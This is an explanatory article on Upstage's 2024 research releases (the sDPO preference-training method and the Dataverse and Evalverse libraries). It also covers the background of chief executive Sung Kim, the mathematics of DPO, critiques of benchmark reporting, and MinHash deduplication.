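# Upstage's 2024 research releases under Sung Kim: sDPO, Dataverse and Evalverse

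## Upstage, Sung Kim and the methods behind the three releases

sDPO, Dataverse and Evalverse are three works on how to make large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The South Korean company Upstage released them in March and April 2024. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, proposed a way of training a model on human preferences in stages. Park, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Dataverse*, presented a library of code for preparing training text, and Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Evalverse*, a library for testing models. Upstage put the code of both libraries online for anyone to use. The company's chief executive is Sung Kim, a computer scientist who co-founded it in 2020.

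### Kim and the authors of the papers

Kim has been a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology since 2009 and is currently on leave. According to the Milken Institute's short biography, *Sung Kim*, his doctoral research used machine learning to predict software bugs, and he was the founding head of Clova AI, the AI division of the Korean internet company Naver, from 2017 to 2020.

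Sung Kim did not write any of the three papers. He is easy to confuse with Sanghoon Kim, who co-wrote the sDPO paper, because English-language sources also spell Sung Kim's first name as Sunghun, Sung Hoon and Seong-hoon. Both men are credited on *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023), by Kim, Park and colleagues, which has 18 authors and lists Sung Kim last. SOLAR 10.7B is a model with 10.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To build it, the team took two copies of the 32-layer model Mistral 7B, cut the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, stacked the remaining 48 layers and trained the result further. Upstage released it on 14 December 2023, and Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Unveils Pre-trained LLM 'Sola'... Joins Global Competition* reported that it ranked first, with a score of 74.2, on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing platform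 Hugging Face.

Eleven people wrote the three 2024 papers, and all of them had worked on SOLAR. Chanjun Park, a technical lead at Upstage, was the corresponding author on each. The papers' claims are therefore the SOLAR team's rather than Kim's. By the time of the revised Dataverse paper, four of its six authors, including Park, listed an employer other than Upstage. Conferences later accepted all three papers, though in tracks for industry papers and software demonstrations. Evalverse appeared at EMNLP 2024 and sDPO at COLING 2025, according to the ACL Anthology's author page for *Wonho Song*, and Dataverse followed at NAACL 2025 as Park, Lee and colleagues (2025).

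Kim's public remarks about research come mostly from press releases and are typical of the form. On 22 June 2023, after a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML accepted seven of the company's papers, Upstage (2023) quoted him as saying he was very happy with the results. In another release on 23 October, after two acceptances at EMNLP, he promised to spend more on research "to make the highest-performing AI more accessible to everyone" (Upstage, 2023).

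Kim was more guarded about methods. When a Hugging Face user asked how Upstage had trained SOLAR, someone, apparently Kim, declined to share details of techniques and datasets, citing "the high level of competition in this field", but noted that the company had released a list of its fine-tuning datasets. The next comment thanks "@hunkim", the handle in Kim's e-mail address on the SOLAR paper. The reply is undated, but if it came soon after SOLAR's release, as the exchange suggests, the papers of spring 2024 disclosed some of what he had withheld.

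SOLAR was only partly open. Anyone may use the base model commercially, but Upstage restricted the instruction-following version to non-commercial use because some of its training data carried that condition. Outsiders could not rebuild either version from scratch because SOLAR started from a Mistral model, and Mistral has disclosed nothing about its training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Solar*.

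Critics alleged that Solar Open 100B, a newer Upstage model, was a copy of a Chinese company's model with some extra training. Kim denied this in a livestreamed briefing on 2 January 2026 and disclosed training logs and checkpoints (saved states of the model from training), Digital Today reported. Upstage published the model and a technical report later that month, and Kim called the release a turning point for Korean AI in Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*. He seems to have made no public statement about sDPO, Dataverse or Evalverse in particular. By October 2026, when it released the small model Solar Mini 4, Upstage was selling one line of models for difficult agent work and a cheaper one for repetitive tasks, according to 이 (2026) in ZDNet Korea's *비용 낮추고 성능 높였다…업스테이지 '솔라 미니 4' 공개*.

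### The stages of making a model

Upstage's *Our journey to expanding the LLM ecosystem*, a company article from around mid-2024, divides LLM development into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and alignment, and lists the three releases among the components of the process. Text collection comes before these phases, and testing comes after them.

Developers first gather and clean text, much of it from the web. Dataverse is a tool for this step. In pretraining, the model then repeatedly predicts the next piece of each text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next piece more probable. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. None of the three releases deals with pretraining, where Upstage's contribution was the layer-stacking method behind SOLAR.

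Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example answers. For SOLAR, the team used up to 52,000 examples from a public collection called Alpaca-GPT4, 100,000 of the 2.9 million in another called OpenOrca, and 52,000 mathematics questions that it had made by rephrasing existing ones.

After SFT, the model is trained on preference data, which consists of questions that each have a chosen (better) and a rejected (worse) answer. sDPO is used at this stage. The term "human preferences" is loose, because the judge is often a strong AI model instead of a person, and sometimes there is no judge. For one of SOLAR's preference sets, Kim and colleagues used their rephrased mathematics questions, labelling the rephrased answer as chosen and the original as rejected. They said they were speculating that the rephrased answer was better.

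Evalverse is for testing models, which happens throughout development, not only at the end. The SOLAR team scored five models after SFT alone to find out which data mixture worked best and whether averaging two models' parameters helped. In a revised version of the SOLAR paper, the team says it used Dataverse for data, sDPO for preference training and Evalverse for tests on its own machines.

### The scores H4 and H6

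Two averages recur in the papers. H6 is the mean score on the six benchmarks of the original Open LLM Leaderboard. H4 is the mean on four of them: ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. These four measure the probability that the model assigns to answers fixed in advance, so the model does not have to write anything.

Which average a paper reports can matter a good deal. The SOLAR paper has scores for a model after SFT and for the same model after one run of preference training:

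| Benchmark | What it tests | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | school science questions | 67.32 | 71.33 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how an everyday scene continues | 85.96 | 88.08 |
| MMLU | knowledge of 57 academic and professional subjects | 65.95 | 65.39 |
| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.80 | 72.45 |
| Winogrande | working out which noun a sentence refers to | 82.08 | 81.93 |
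| GSM8K | school mathematics problems in words | 66.57 | 62.32 |
| **H4** | mean of the first four | 69.51 | 74.31 |
| **H6** | mean of all six | 71.11 | 73.58 |

The model gained 4.8 points on H4 but only about half that on H6, because H4 leaves out the mathematics test, on which the model got worse. Most of the gain on either average comes from TruthfulQA. The sDPO paper's main comparison uses H4, so it also leaves out the mathematics test. The four scores behind the H4 of 74.31 exactly match those Kim and colleagues report for their sDPO model. It is probably the same model, although the two papers list different preference data for it.

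### Direct preference optimization

sDPO is a modification of direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then let the language model write answers and adjust it so that it earns high rewards without moving too far from where it started. This takes several models at once and a lot of computation. DPO has no reward model and needs no new answers during training.

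DPO needs two copies of the language model. Training changes the parameters of the target model, while the reference model stays fixed as the baseline for measuring that change. Both normally start as the SFT model. For each preference pair, both models compute the probability of the chosen answer and of the rejected one.

The loss (the number that training tries to make small) follows from the older procedure in a few steps. Reinforcement learning looks for the model that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference's. Mathematicians already knew the exact solution of this problem. For a question x and an answer y, with reward r, the best model π* satisfies

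π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, it takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. It is impractical to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

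An answer's reward is thus, up to a constant, a matter of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference does. The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, in which the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same question, so the awkward Z(x) terms cancel. In the notation of the sDPO paper, what remains for each pair is

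loss = −log σ(β · [γ_target − γ_ref])

Here γ is the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's under a given model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.04. Then γ_ref = log(0.02/0.04) = −0.69, so the reference model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. The target model starts out identical to the reference, so the difference between γ_target and γ_ref is zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After some training, the target model gives the chosen answer 0.03 and the rejected one 0.015, so γ_target = +0.69 and the difference is 1.39. The loss has then fallen only to 0.63 if β = 0.1, but to 0.41 if β = 0.5.

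β therefore controls how far the target has to move before the loss is satisfied. To get the loss down to 0.41, the target must raise the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of 4 if β is 0.5, and by a factor of 1,024 if β is 0.1. A small β lets the target wander far from the reference, and a large β keeps it close. The formula has no separate penalty for wandering. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also explains, the constraint enters through the reference model.

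Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the target model, measured against the reference model, still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. With it, DPO did at least as well as the usual reinforcement learning method at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

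The loss depends only on ratios. A target that gave the two invented answers probabilities of 0.01 and 0.005 would have the same loss as one that gave them 0.03 and 0.015, even though the first target would make the better answer less probable than it was at the start.

The choice of reference also affects whether the loss shows an improvement. At β = 0.1, a target model that assigns the two answers equal probability has a loss of 0.66 against the invented reference, which favoured the worse answer two to one. That is lower than the starting value of 0.69. Against a reference that favoured the better answer two to one, the same target would have a loss of 0.73, and training would push it harder towards the better answer. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to keep one reference throughout training, whereas sDPO replaces the reference between stages.

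## sDPO: preference training in stages

Developers normally run DPO on all their preference data at once, with the SFT model as the reference. Kim and colleagues thought this model a poor reference because it has not been trained on preferences. They could not use a stronger proprietary model such as GPT-4 instead, since DPO needs the probability of each given answer and OpenAI does not supply it. Open models that others have trained on preferences are another option, but a suitable one may not exist, and the developer has no control over how it was made. In stepwise DPO (sDPO), the developer trains on one part of the data at a time, producing better reference models along the way.

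### The algorithm

The procedure starts with an SFT model, S, and preference data from several sources.

1. Measure S's reward accuracy on each source. This is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher reward than the rejected one.
2. Sort the sources from the highest accuracy to the lowest. Each source becomes one of T parts, with the easiest first.
3. Run DPO on the first part, with S as both the target and the reference. Call the result M1.
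4. Run DPO on the second part, with M1 as both the starting target and the new fixed reference. Call the result M2.
5. Continue in the same way through part T. The last result is the finished model.

Every pair belongs to exactly one part, so the finished model has trained on as much data as it would have under DPO.

The paper does not fully specify the first step. DPO's reward compares the target model with the reference model, and the two start out identical, so every answer has the same reward and no pair can count as correctly ranked. The team may have compared the answers' raw probabilities instead, but the paper includes neither an explanation nor the accuracies.

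sDPO needs no new data. In this it differs from self-rewarding language models, a method that other researchers developed at about the same time, in which the model writes and judges new preference pairs between rounds of DPO. Kim and colleagues suggested combining the two.

sDPO is easily confused with Step-DPO, which works on steps of reasoning. In sDPO the steps are training runs, and each preference concerns a whole answer. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "step-wise DPO" for training on reasoning steps. Its model wrote six candidates for the next line of a mathematical solution, compared them in pairs, and then trained to prefer the best to the worst. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* also lists an unrelated SDPO, with a capital S, for selected segments of conversations.

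### The pilot test

Before trying sDPO, Kim and colleagues tested whether the choice of reference model matters. They trained two SFT models of 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs based on GPT-4's ratings, and varied only the reference. The figures are H4 scores:

| Reference model | Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 65.84 | 66.10 |
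| The SFT model itself | 68.87 | 68.41 |
| SOLAR-0-70B, a much larger model | 67.86 | 68.90 |
| Intel-7B-DPO, already trained on preferences | 70.13 | 69.72 |

Intel's small model was the best reference for both. The large one helped in one case and hurt in the other. The team concluded that a reference model's prior preference training matters more than its size, though they based this on only one such model.

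In the pilot, the target started as the SFT model and the reference was a different model, whereas in sDPO the two start each stage as the same model. Starting from different models had produced the best scores in the pilot, but the team decided against it for sDPO after trying to start the second stage from S with M1 as the reference. The initial loss was much higher, and they judged the training less stable.

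### Results on SOLAR 10.7B

For the main experiment, the team trained SOLAR 10.7B, after SFT, on about 12,000 preference pairs from OpenOrca and then about 60,000 from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. They used OpenOrca first because they considered it easier. They compared the result with a single DPO run on all the data and with sDPO on randomly divided data.

| Benchmark | DPO | sDPO, random parts | sDPO, easier source first |
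|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 69.62 | 69.20 | 71.33 |
| HellaSwag | 87.16 | 87.27 | 88.08 |
| MMLU | 66.00 | 65.96 | 65.39 |
| TruthfulQA | 67.90 | 67.81 | 72.45 |
| **H4** | 72.67 | 72.56 | 74.31 |
| EQ-Bench | 61.02 | – | 68.83 |
| MT-Bench | 7.35 | – | 7.43 |

The SFT model had an H4 score of 69.51, so DPO added 3.16 points and sDPO added 4.80. TruthfulQA accounts for about 69% of sDPO's net gain over DPO. ARC and HellaSwag scores were also higher with sDPO than with DPO, but by less, and the MMLU score was 0.61 points lower.

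Kim and colleagues stressed that their model beat much larger ones, including Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct, which has about 47 billion parameters and an H4 score of 73.40. Its lead over Mixtral also depends on TruthfulQA, since Mixtral averages 76.3 on the other three benchmarks and the sDPO model averages 74.9.

EQ-Bench and MT-Bench are useful additions because the model has to write its answers. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, DPO barely improved on the SFT model's 60.48, while sDPO added more than eight points, the largest difference in the paper. EQ-Bench requires answers in a fixed format that a program can read, so some of the gain may come from better formatting. On MT-Bench, where a strong language model scores conversations out of ten, sDPO led DPO by only 0.08. The team reported one score per model and no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a small difference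 is due to chance.

### Order or reference?

The run with random parts replaced the reference model between stages, just as the ordered run did. It scored no better than DPO, so changing the reference did not help by itself. Its scores were within 0.42 of DPO's on every benchmark.

The team did not run DPO on OpenOrca first and UltraFeedback second with S as the reference throughout, so the gain could come from the order alone or from the order and the new reference together. They did not try the reverse order either.

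It is also unclear whether the order worked because of difficulty. With two sources, "easy to hard" means OpenOrca before UltraFeedback, and the two also differ in size and origin. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that raising the quality of the chosen answers consistently improved DPO, while the quality of the rejected answers mattered much less. If UltraFeedback's chosen answers are better than OpenOrca's, training on it last might help regardless of its difficulty.

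### The lower-bound argument

Kim and colleagues explained sDPO by describing the reference model as a lower bound. DPO pushes γ_target, the target model's log-ratio of chosen to rejected response probabilities, above γ_ref, the same log-ratio for the reference model. A reference model with a higher γ_ref should therefore make the target model learn stricter preferences.

To check that γ_ref rises, they computed its mean on the UltraFeedback pairs. It was −38.60 for S and −25.10 for M1, neither of which had trained on those pairs. So the first stage, on OpenOrca alone, raised γ on the other source. M1 still gave the rejected answers higher probabilities on average. Length may help explain this, because the probability of a whole answer shrinks with every added word, so γ depends on the lengths of the two answers as well as on their quality. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, part of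 the rise might also come from a shift towards longer answers.

"Lower bound" is too strong a term. The loss is finite for any gap between the models, so γ_target can end up below γ_ref on a particular pair. In the second stage, M1 is both the reference and the starting target, so γ_target starts out equal to γ_ref.

What the new reference does is cancel the credit for earlier progress. The paper does not state β and refers instead to the settings of an earlier model, Zephyr. A common value is 0.1. Measured against S, M1 is ahead by 13.5 on the average UltraFeedback pair, and the loss for such a gap is

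−log σ(0.1 × 13.5) ≈ 0.23

With M1 as the reference, the gap is zero and the loss returns to 0.69. The pair's weight in training rises from 0.21 to 0.50, so its gradient at the start of the second stage is about 2.4 times as large as it would be with the old reference.

This resembles lowering β. Suppose that two stages learn the same reward, r, and that each reaches DPO's ideal solution. Leaving out the constant Z(x), the results are

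π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = π₀ · exp(2r/β) = π₀ · exp(r/(β/2))

Two stages thus give the same result as one run with half the β. In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) derived the general case, in which the rewards of successive stages add up. Pan and colleagues obtained the same 1/β exponent without the Bradley–Terry formula for preferences, assuming that chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, so the argument does not depend on that formula.

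A fair comparison would therefore include DPO with a lower β, which is simpler to run than sDPO, but the paper doesn't have one. The closest test is again the run with random parts, since training on two random samples of the same data should produce roughly the same reward. That run showed no gain, which suggests that a lower β would not have closed the gap on H4. The evidence is weak, though, because real training stops well short of the ideal solution.

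Kim and colleagues also measured γ for M2, the finished model, which had trained on the UltraFeedback pairs, and found a mean of 84.35. They called this value "absurdly high" for a lower bound and took it as a sign of overfitting. They warned that developers who borrow an open model as their reference often do not know what data it has seen, and may pick one that has already trained on their own preference pairs. The same caution applies to the pilot test, whose best reference was a borrowed model.

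The team acknowledged more general limitations. They had experimented mostly with SOLAR 10.7B, on limited computing resources, and thought there might be better ways to divide more complicated datasets. They also wanted tests of whether people or strong AI models prefer the resulting answers, which H4 does not measure, although the training is meant to produce preferred answers.

### Staged training in later work

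*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* covers sDPO in one sentence, alongside a similar method called Curri-DPO. Three later experimental papers neither cite sDPO nor test it by name, but they share much of its design and include some of the comparisons that Kim and colleagues left out.

Pulkit Pattnaik and colleagues published Curri-DPO in 2024. They took four ranked answers to each question and made three pairs, each with the best answer as the chosen one. The pair with the worst answer is the easiest, since the difference in quality is largest, and the pair with the second-best is the hardest. Training runs in three stages, from the easiest pairs to the hardest, with a new reference model for each stage. sDPO assigns a difficulty to each dataset as a whole rather than to each pair.

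Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, ran the control that the sDPO paper lacks. They took three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from which other developers had removed the safety training, and retrained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. A pair counted as easy if the model's own answer already resembled the safe one. They trained each model three times per method and measured how often it gave harmful answers to unfamiliar kinds of request. Averaged over the three models and three tests, the rates were:

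| Method | Order of the data | Reference model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | random | fixed | 23.5% |
| Sequential | easy to hard | fixed | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | three stages, easy to hard, shuffled within each | updated | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | a pool that gradually admits harder pairs | fixed | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | three stages, each with such a pool | updated | 9.9% |

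Their version of Curri-DPO is the closest to sDPO. It did barely better than the same easy-to-hard order with a fixed reference, so on this measure nearly all of its advantage over standard DPO could have come from the order. Stages and new references seem to have helped more when combined with the gradually growing pool, where the rate fell by another four points. That combination is Staged-Competence, the method Kumar and colleagues proposed. It lowered MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

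They also found that Staged-Competence separated safe from unsafe answers by a margin about 2.5 times as wide as standard DPO's, and that the margin jumped whenever a new stage began. They attributed the jumps to the harder data, but the new reference model explains them equally well. It resets the loss to 0.69 at the start of each stage, and three stages with the same reward would in theory triple the margin. Because they kept β at 0.1 for every method, their results cannot separate the benefit of stages from that of a lower β.

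Li and colleagues tested sorting the training data and updating the reference model, separately and together, on LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, here meaning descriptions that contradict the picture. On a test with 300 cases, 9.0% of the model's descriptions contained invented objects after training with neither method. The rate was 9.7% with sorting alone, 9.0% with updating alone and 7.0% with both. On a second test, with 96 images, the hallucination rate was 41.7% with neither, 37.5% with sorting alone, 39.6% with updating alone and 32.3% with both.

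This supports sDPO's combination better than anything in the sDPO paper, though the numbers are small. A difference of two percentage points on the first test amounts to six descriptions. Li and colleagues also tried the reverse order, from hard to easy, and the rate of invented objects rose with each stage, from 10.0% to 12.3%.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also tested random stages. Its method sorts preference pairs by how complex the question is and how clearly one answer beats the other, and replaces the reference model whenever the target model has drifted far enough from it. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, standard DPO scored 8.15 on MT-Bench, random stages 8.08, and stages sorted only by the clarity of the preference 8.28. The best method, in which the model's own progress determined the next group of pairs,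 scored 8.52. As with SOLAR, random stages brought no benefit, and a second model on a different dataset showed the same pattern of results.

These scores are averages of five runs, and the standard deviation for DPO was 0.05. sDPO's lead of 0.08 on the same benchmark comes from single runs, so it could easily be chance if SOLAR's scores vary by a similar amount. The lead on EQ-Bench is less likely to be chance.

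### Preference training in Solar Open

Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (January 2026) describes a different approach to this phase for a model with 102 billion parameters. SFT uses complete chains of reasoning that led to correct solutions, and reinforcement learning follows with a method called SnapPO. SnapPO generates answers, computes rewards and trains the model in separate processes, each of which stores its results for later use. Developers can therefore add computers or new kinds of reward without rebuilding the whole system.

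Upstage used SnapPO both to improve reasoning and for alignment, for which it had previously used sDPO. The report's introduction, which sets out the company's main methods, does not mention sDPO. Upstage did order the pretraining data in stages, from broad, noisy text to carefully selected text. It also expected to enlarge the model later to about 200 billion parameters with the layer-stacking method from SOLAR 10.7B.

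## Dataverse: a library for preparing training text

Dataverse is for preparing training text, the first step in making a model, whereas sDPO is used near the end. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. According to Park and colleagues, such data is full of duplicates, junk, hidden biases and pages that are too short or too wordy. There is too much of it to check by hand or process on one computer. Developers already had open-source programs for particular jobs, such as deduplication (removing identical or nearly identical texts), but they often had to combine several. Dataverse puts the common jobs into one library. It is unrelated to the Dataverse Project, the software behind Harvard's repository of research data.

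### Building a pipeline

Dataverse is a tool for extract, transform, load (ETL), which means collecting data, processing it and storing the result. Each operation is a block, a Python function that receives data and passes it on. A registry holds the available functions, about 50 in all. The user defines a pipeline in a configuration, which lists the chosen blocks in order with the settings for each, and changes the pipeline by editing that list. The first block must load data, for example from Hugging Face or a local file.

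The blocks run on Apache Spark, an open-source system that splits a dataset into pieces and processes them on many computers at once. Users who don't have enough computers can rent them from Amazon by adding the argument `emr=True` to the command that starts the pipeline, and Dataverse then sets up the rented machines. It can also read and write files in Amazon's online storage.

Users can add functions of their own with a decorator, a line of Python above a function that hands the function to other code. Dataverse's decorator, `@register_etl`, puts the function into the registry. The function must accept two inputs, the Spark session and the data. A block that drops texts of fewer than 50 words could look like this:

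```python
@register_etl
def cleaning___length___drop_short(spark, data, min_words=50, *args, **kwargs):
    return data.filter(lambda row: len(row["text"].split()) >= min_words)
```

The user then adds it to the configuration like any other block:

```python
{'name': 'cleaning___length___drop_short', 'args': {'min_words': 50}}
```

Dataverse can generate fake data for testing. Users can also end the list after any block to check the data at that point before starting a large run.

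### Finding near-duplicates

Park and colleagues' project page gives a small example with four blocks. The first loads about 2,590 questions from the ARC science benchmark, and the second keeps a random half, about 1,290. The third removes near-duplicates, dropping about 150 questions (12%) and leaving about 1,140. The fourth saves the result.

It looks for texts with a high Jaccard similarity. Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, in *Mining of Massive Datasets*, define this as the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. Here, each set contains every sequence of five consecutive words in a question. Take two invented questions:

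- Which gas do plants take in from the air during photosynthesis?
- Which gas do plants take in from the air at night?

Each has 11 words and therefore seven five-word sequences. The first nine words are the same, so the questions share five sequences, and each has two of its own. The similarity is

5 / (5 + 2 + 2) = 5/9 ≈ 0.56

Calculating this for every pair soon becomes impractical. The 1,290 questions form about 830,000 pairs, but a billion web pages would form about 500 quadrillion. Sabr Research's *Deduplication at Scale* explains the standard shortcut, which is to estimate the similarity with MinHash and search for likely matches with locality-sensitive hashing.

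MinHash uses a hash function to turn each five-word sequence into a random-looking number, and the same sequence always gets the same number. For each question, the program keeps only the smallest number. The two plant questions contain nine different sequences between them, and each is equally likely to get the smallest number. The questions have the same minimum only if the sequence with the smallest number is one of the five they share, so the probability of a match is 5/9, which is the Jaccard similarity. By default, Dataverse repeats this with 250 hash functions, so it keeps 250 numbers for each document, even a long web page. The plant questions should match on about 139 of them.

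Locality-sensitive hashing avoids comparing every pair of these lists. The program cuts each list into bands and picks out texts that agree on every number in at least one band. With b bands of r numbers, two texts of similarity s have this chance of becoming a candidate pair:

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 25 bands of 10 numbers, the chance is about 7% for the plant questions, 51% for a pair with a similarity of 0.7, and over 99.9% for a pair at 0.9. The user sets the similarity above which two texts should count as duplicates, and Dataverse calculates the bands from that threshold. NVIDIA's *Fuzzy Duplicate Removal*, which documents a similar tool, describes the remaining steps: the program links the candidates into groups and keeps one text from each.

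Upstage's library documentation (*etl.deduplication*) gives a default threshold of 0.7, which would probably keep both plant questions. The example on the project page uses 0.1, which would almost certainly remove one of them, even though their answers differ (carbon dioxide and oxygen).

At a threshold of 0.1, two questions can count as duplicates just because they share a stock phrase. A 20-word question has 16 five-word sequences. If two such questions both start with "Which of the following is an example of" and share nothing else, they have four sequences in common out of 28, a similarity of 0.14. Many of the 150 dropped questions were therefore probably not duplicates in any useful sense. A few may have been dropped for being too short, since Dataverse took this code from a library called text-dedup, which also removes texts below a minimum length, according to its *MinHash + LSH*.

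The example is only a demonstration, but copying its settings for real training data could remove a lot of good text. Other tools have much stricter defaults. OpenDCAI's *MinHashDeduplicateFilter* (2025) sets the threshold at 0.9, and the default bands in NVIDIA's tool correspond to roughly 0.8, measured on sequences of 24 characters.

### Claims about ease of use

Park and colleagues compared Dataverse with five other open-source libraries:

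| Library | Processing system | Expandable | Difficulty of customizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-dedup | Spark | no | – |
| DPS | Spark | no | – |
| deduplicate-text-datasets | Rust | no | – |
| Dolma | Rust | no | – |
| Datatrove | Slurm | yes | high |
| Dataverse | Spark | yes | low |

The team assigned these ratings themselves. They rated Datatrove as difficult because its users have to change code in several places and fit it into a complicated class hierarchy, whereas a Dataverse user writes one function and registers it. That is plausible for a simple operation like the one above, but the team did not ask any users to try both libraries. They also did not measure speed or train a model on Dataverse's output to see whether it was any better, so the paper mainly describes the software.

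The "expandable" column is also a little unfair. Dataverse's two functions for finding near-duplicates are adapted from text-dedup and DPS, both of which are marked "no" in the table. Its Common Crawl loader comes from a Facebook project, as noted in Upstage's *etl.data_ingestion*. The borrowing is reasonable, since *Open Source All About Data Processing, Dataverse* (Choi, Lee and Park, 2024) presents the library as a central place for functions scattered across other libraries. But it means Dataverse's main contribution is the common interface.

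The paper lists bias mitigation, toxicity removal and decontamination as natively supported, but Park and colleagues' project page marks all three as works in progress. The paper's ethics statement also cites the unfinished bias mitigation as a partial safeguard. The documentation page for decontamination, Upstage's *etl.decontamination*, has a one-sentence definition and no functions. This is a serious gap for a company that promotes its models with benchmark scores, because decontamination removes benchmark questions from the training data, and a model that has already seen them can score too high.

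Park and colleagues acknowledged two other limitations. Dataverse handled only text, although they planned to add images and video. It also needed experienced data engineers to tune Spark for the best performance, and the default settings might not make full use of Spark. According to the project page, people who know little about Spark can use the library easily. That can be true for small jobs, but Dataverse is meant for huge datasets, and users still need an expert to make it run well at that scale.

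### Solar Mini and the 1T Club

Upstage used Dataverse to prepare data for Solar Mini, which seems to be the commercial name for SOLAR 10.7B. Amazon's *Upstage Launches Small Language Model on AWS* (2024) gives Solar Mini the same number of parameters and leaderboard score as SOLAR 10.7B. Some of the data came from the 1T Club, an alliance of companies and other organizations that supplied Upstage with Korean text.

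Upstage's *Building a Native LLM* (2023) announced the club on 14 August 2023. The club aimed to collect a trillion tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes) of Korean, because Korean made up only about 0.017% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3. Each partner would contribute at least 100 million words of text, such as books, news articles or reports. In return, a partner that supplied 100 million tokens could process the same number for free with Upstage's model. Each partner would also receive a share of the profits from selling access to the model, in proportion to its contribution. Upstage promised to use the text only for pretraining. Sung Kim said that the club would protect the rights of data providers and help Upstage build models that reflect Korean culture.

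This arrangement was one reason Upstage made Dataverse public. Choi and colleagues wrote that sharing profits fairly required openness about how Upstage processed the data. Deduplication could affect a partner's share if Upstage counted tokens after cleaning, though it didn't explain in either announcement when it counted them. Publishing the code at least let partners see how the functions worked.

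Choi and colleagues also reported that Upstage had cut a dataset of patents to 30% of its original size "without compromising quality or distribution". They did not say how they had checked this or which functions and thresholds they had used. A large cut is plausible because patents repeat a lot of standard language, but a low threshold can also cause a large cut by deleting texts that merely share phrases, as the ARC example shows.

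The project page lists no users besides Upstage, which asked others to send examples. Dataverse had 562 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub in October 2026 and had gained none in the previous 30 days, according to SourcePulse's *dataverse by UpstageAI*. Stars are a poor measure of use, but they suggest the library attracted some early attention and very little later.

### The end of development

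Upstage archived the code on 21 October 2024, less than seven months after releasing it. The only evidence for the exact date is a copy of the GitHub page, but it is consistent with SourcePulse's entry, which puts the last change to the code about two years before October 2026. Archiving made the project read-only, so people can still download the code and develop their own versions under its licence, but they cannot submit improvements to the original. When the paper appeared at NAACL in April 2025, Park and colleagues still wrote in the abstract that they had opened the library "to welcome community contribution", the same words they had used a year earlier.

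The team had largely broken up by then. Four authors who were at Upstage when Park and colleagues posted the first version on 28 March 2024 listed other employers in the revision of 4 March 2025. Gyoungjin Gim and Sukyung Lee were core contributors to Solar Open in January 2026, but the other four authors are not on its contributor list. Upstage may have stopped maintaining Dataverse because it lost most of the people who knew the code, though the company gave no reason on the project page.

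Dataverse processes a dataset and saves the result before training starts. Upstage's later reports describe a different method. For Solar Open, Upstage built three filters into the training program, which applied them as it loaded the text. One removed garbled or repetitive text, another scored each document from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a third grouped documents by topic so that the team could choose more from useful subjects. The team could tighten the filters during training, eventually keeping only the top 35% by educational score, without storing several versions of the 19.7-trillion-token dataset.

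The report does not mention Dataverse. It credits the idea of educational scoring to FineWeb-Edu, citing work led by Guilherme Penedo. Penedo is also the first author of Datatrove, the library that Park and colleagues had rated as difficult to customize. The 19.7 trillion tokens included 1.1 trillion of general Korean text, slightly more than the 1T Club's target, but Upstage does not list the club among its sources.

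Deduplication is more prominent in Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with 250 billion parameters. The team reduced 20 trillion tokens of initially cleaned text to 10 trillion. They removed exact copies and semantic duplicates, which are texts that have much the same meaning even if the wording differs. MinHash would miss many semantic duplicates because it depends on shared sequences of words. The team also scored every dataset for quality and tracked how rare each type of text was. The section on data does not name the software they used.

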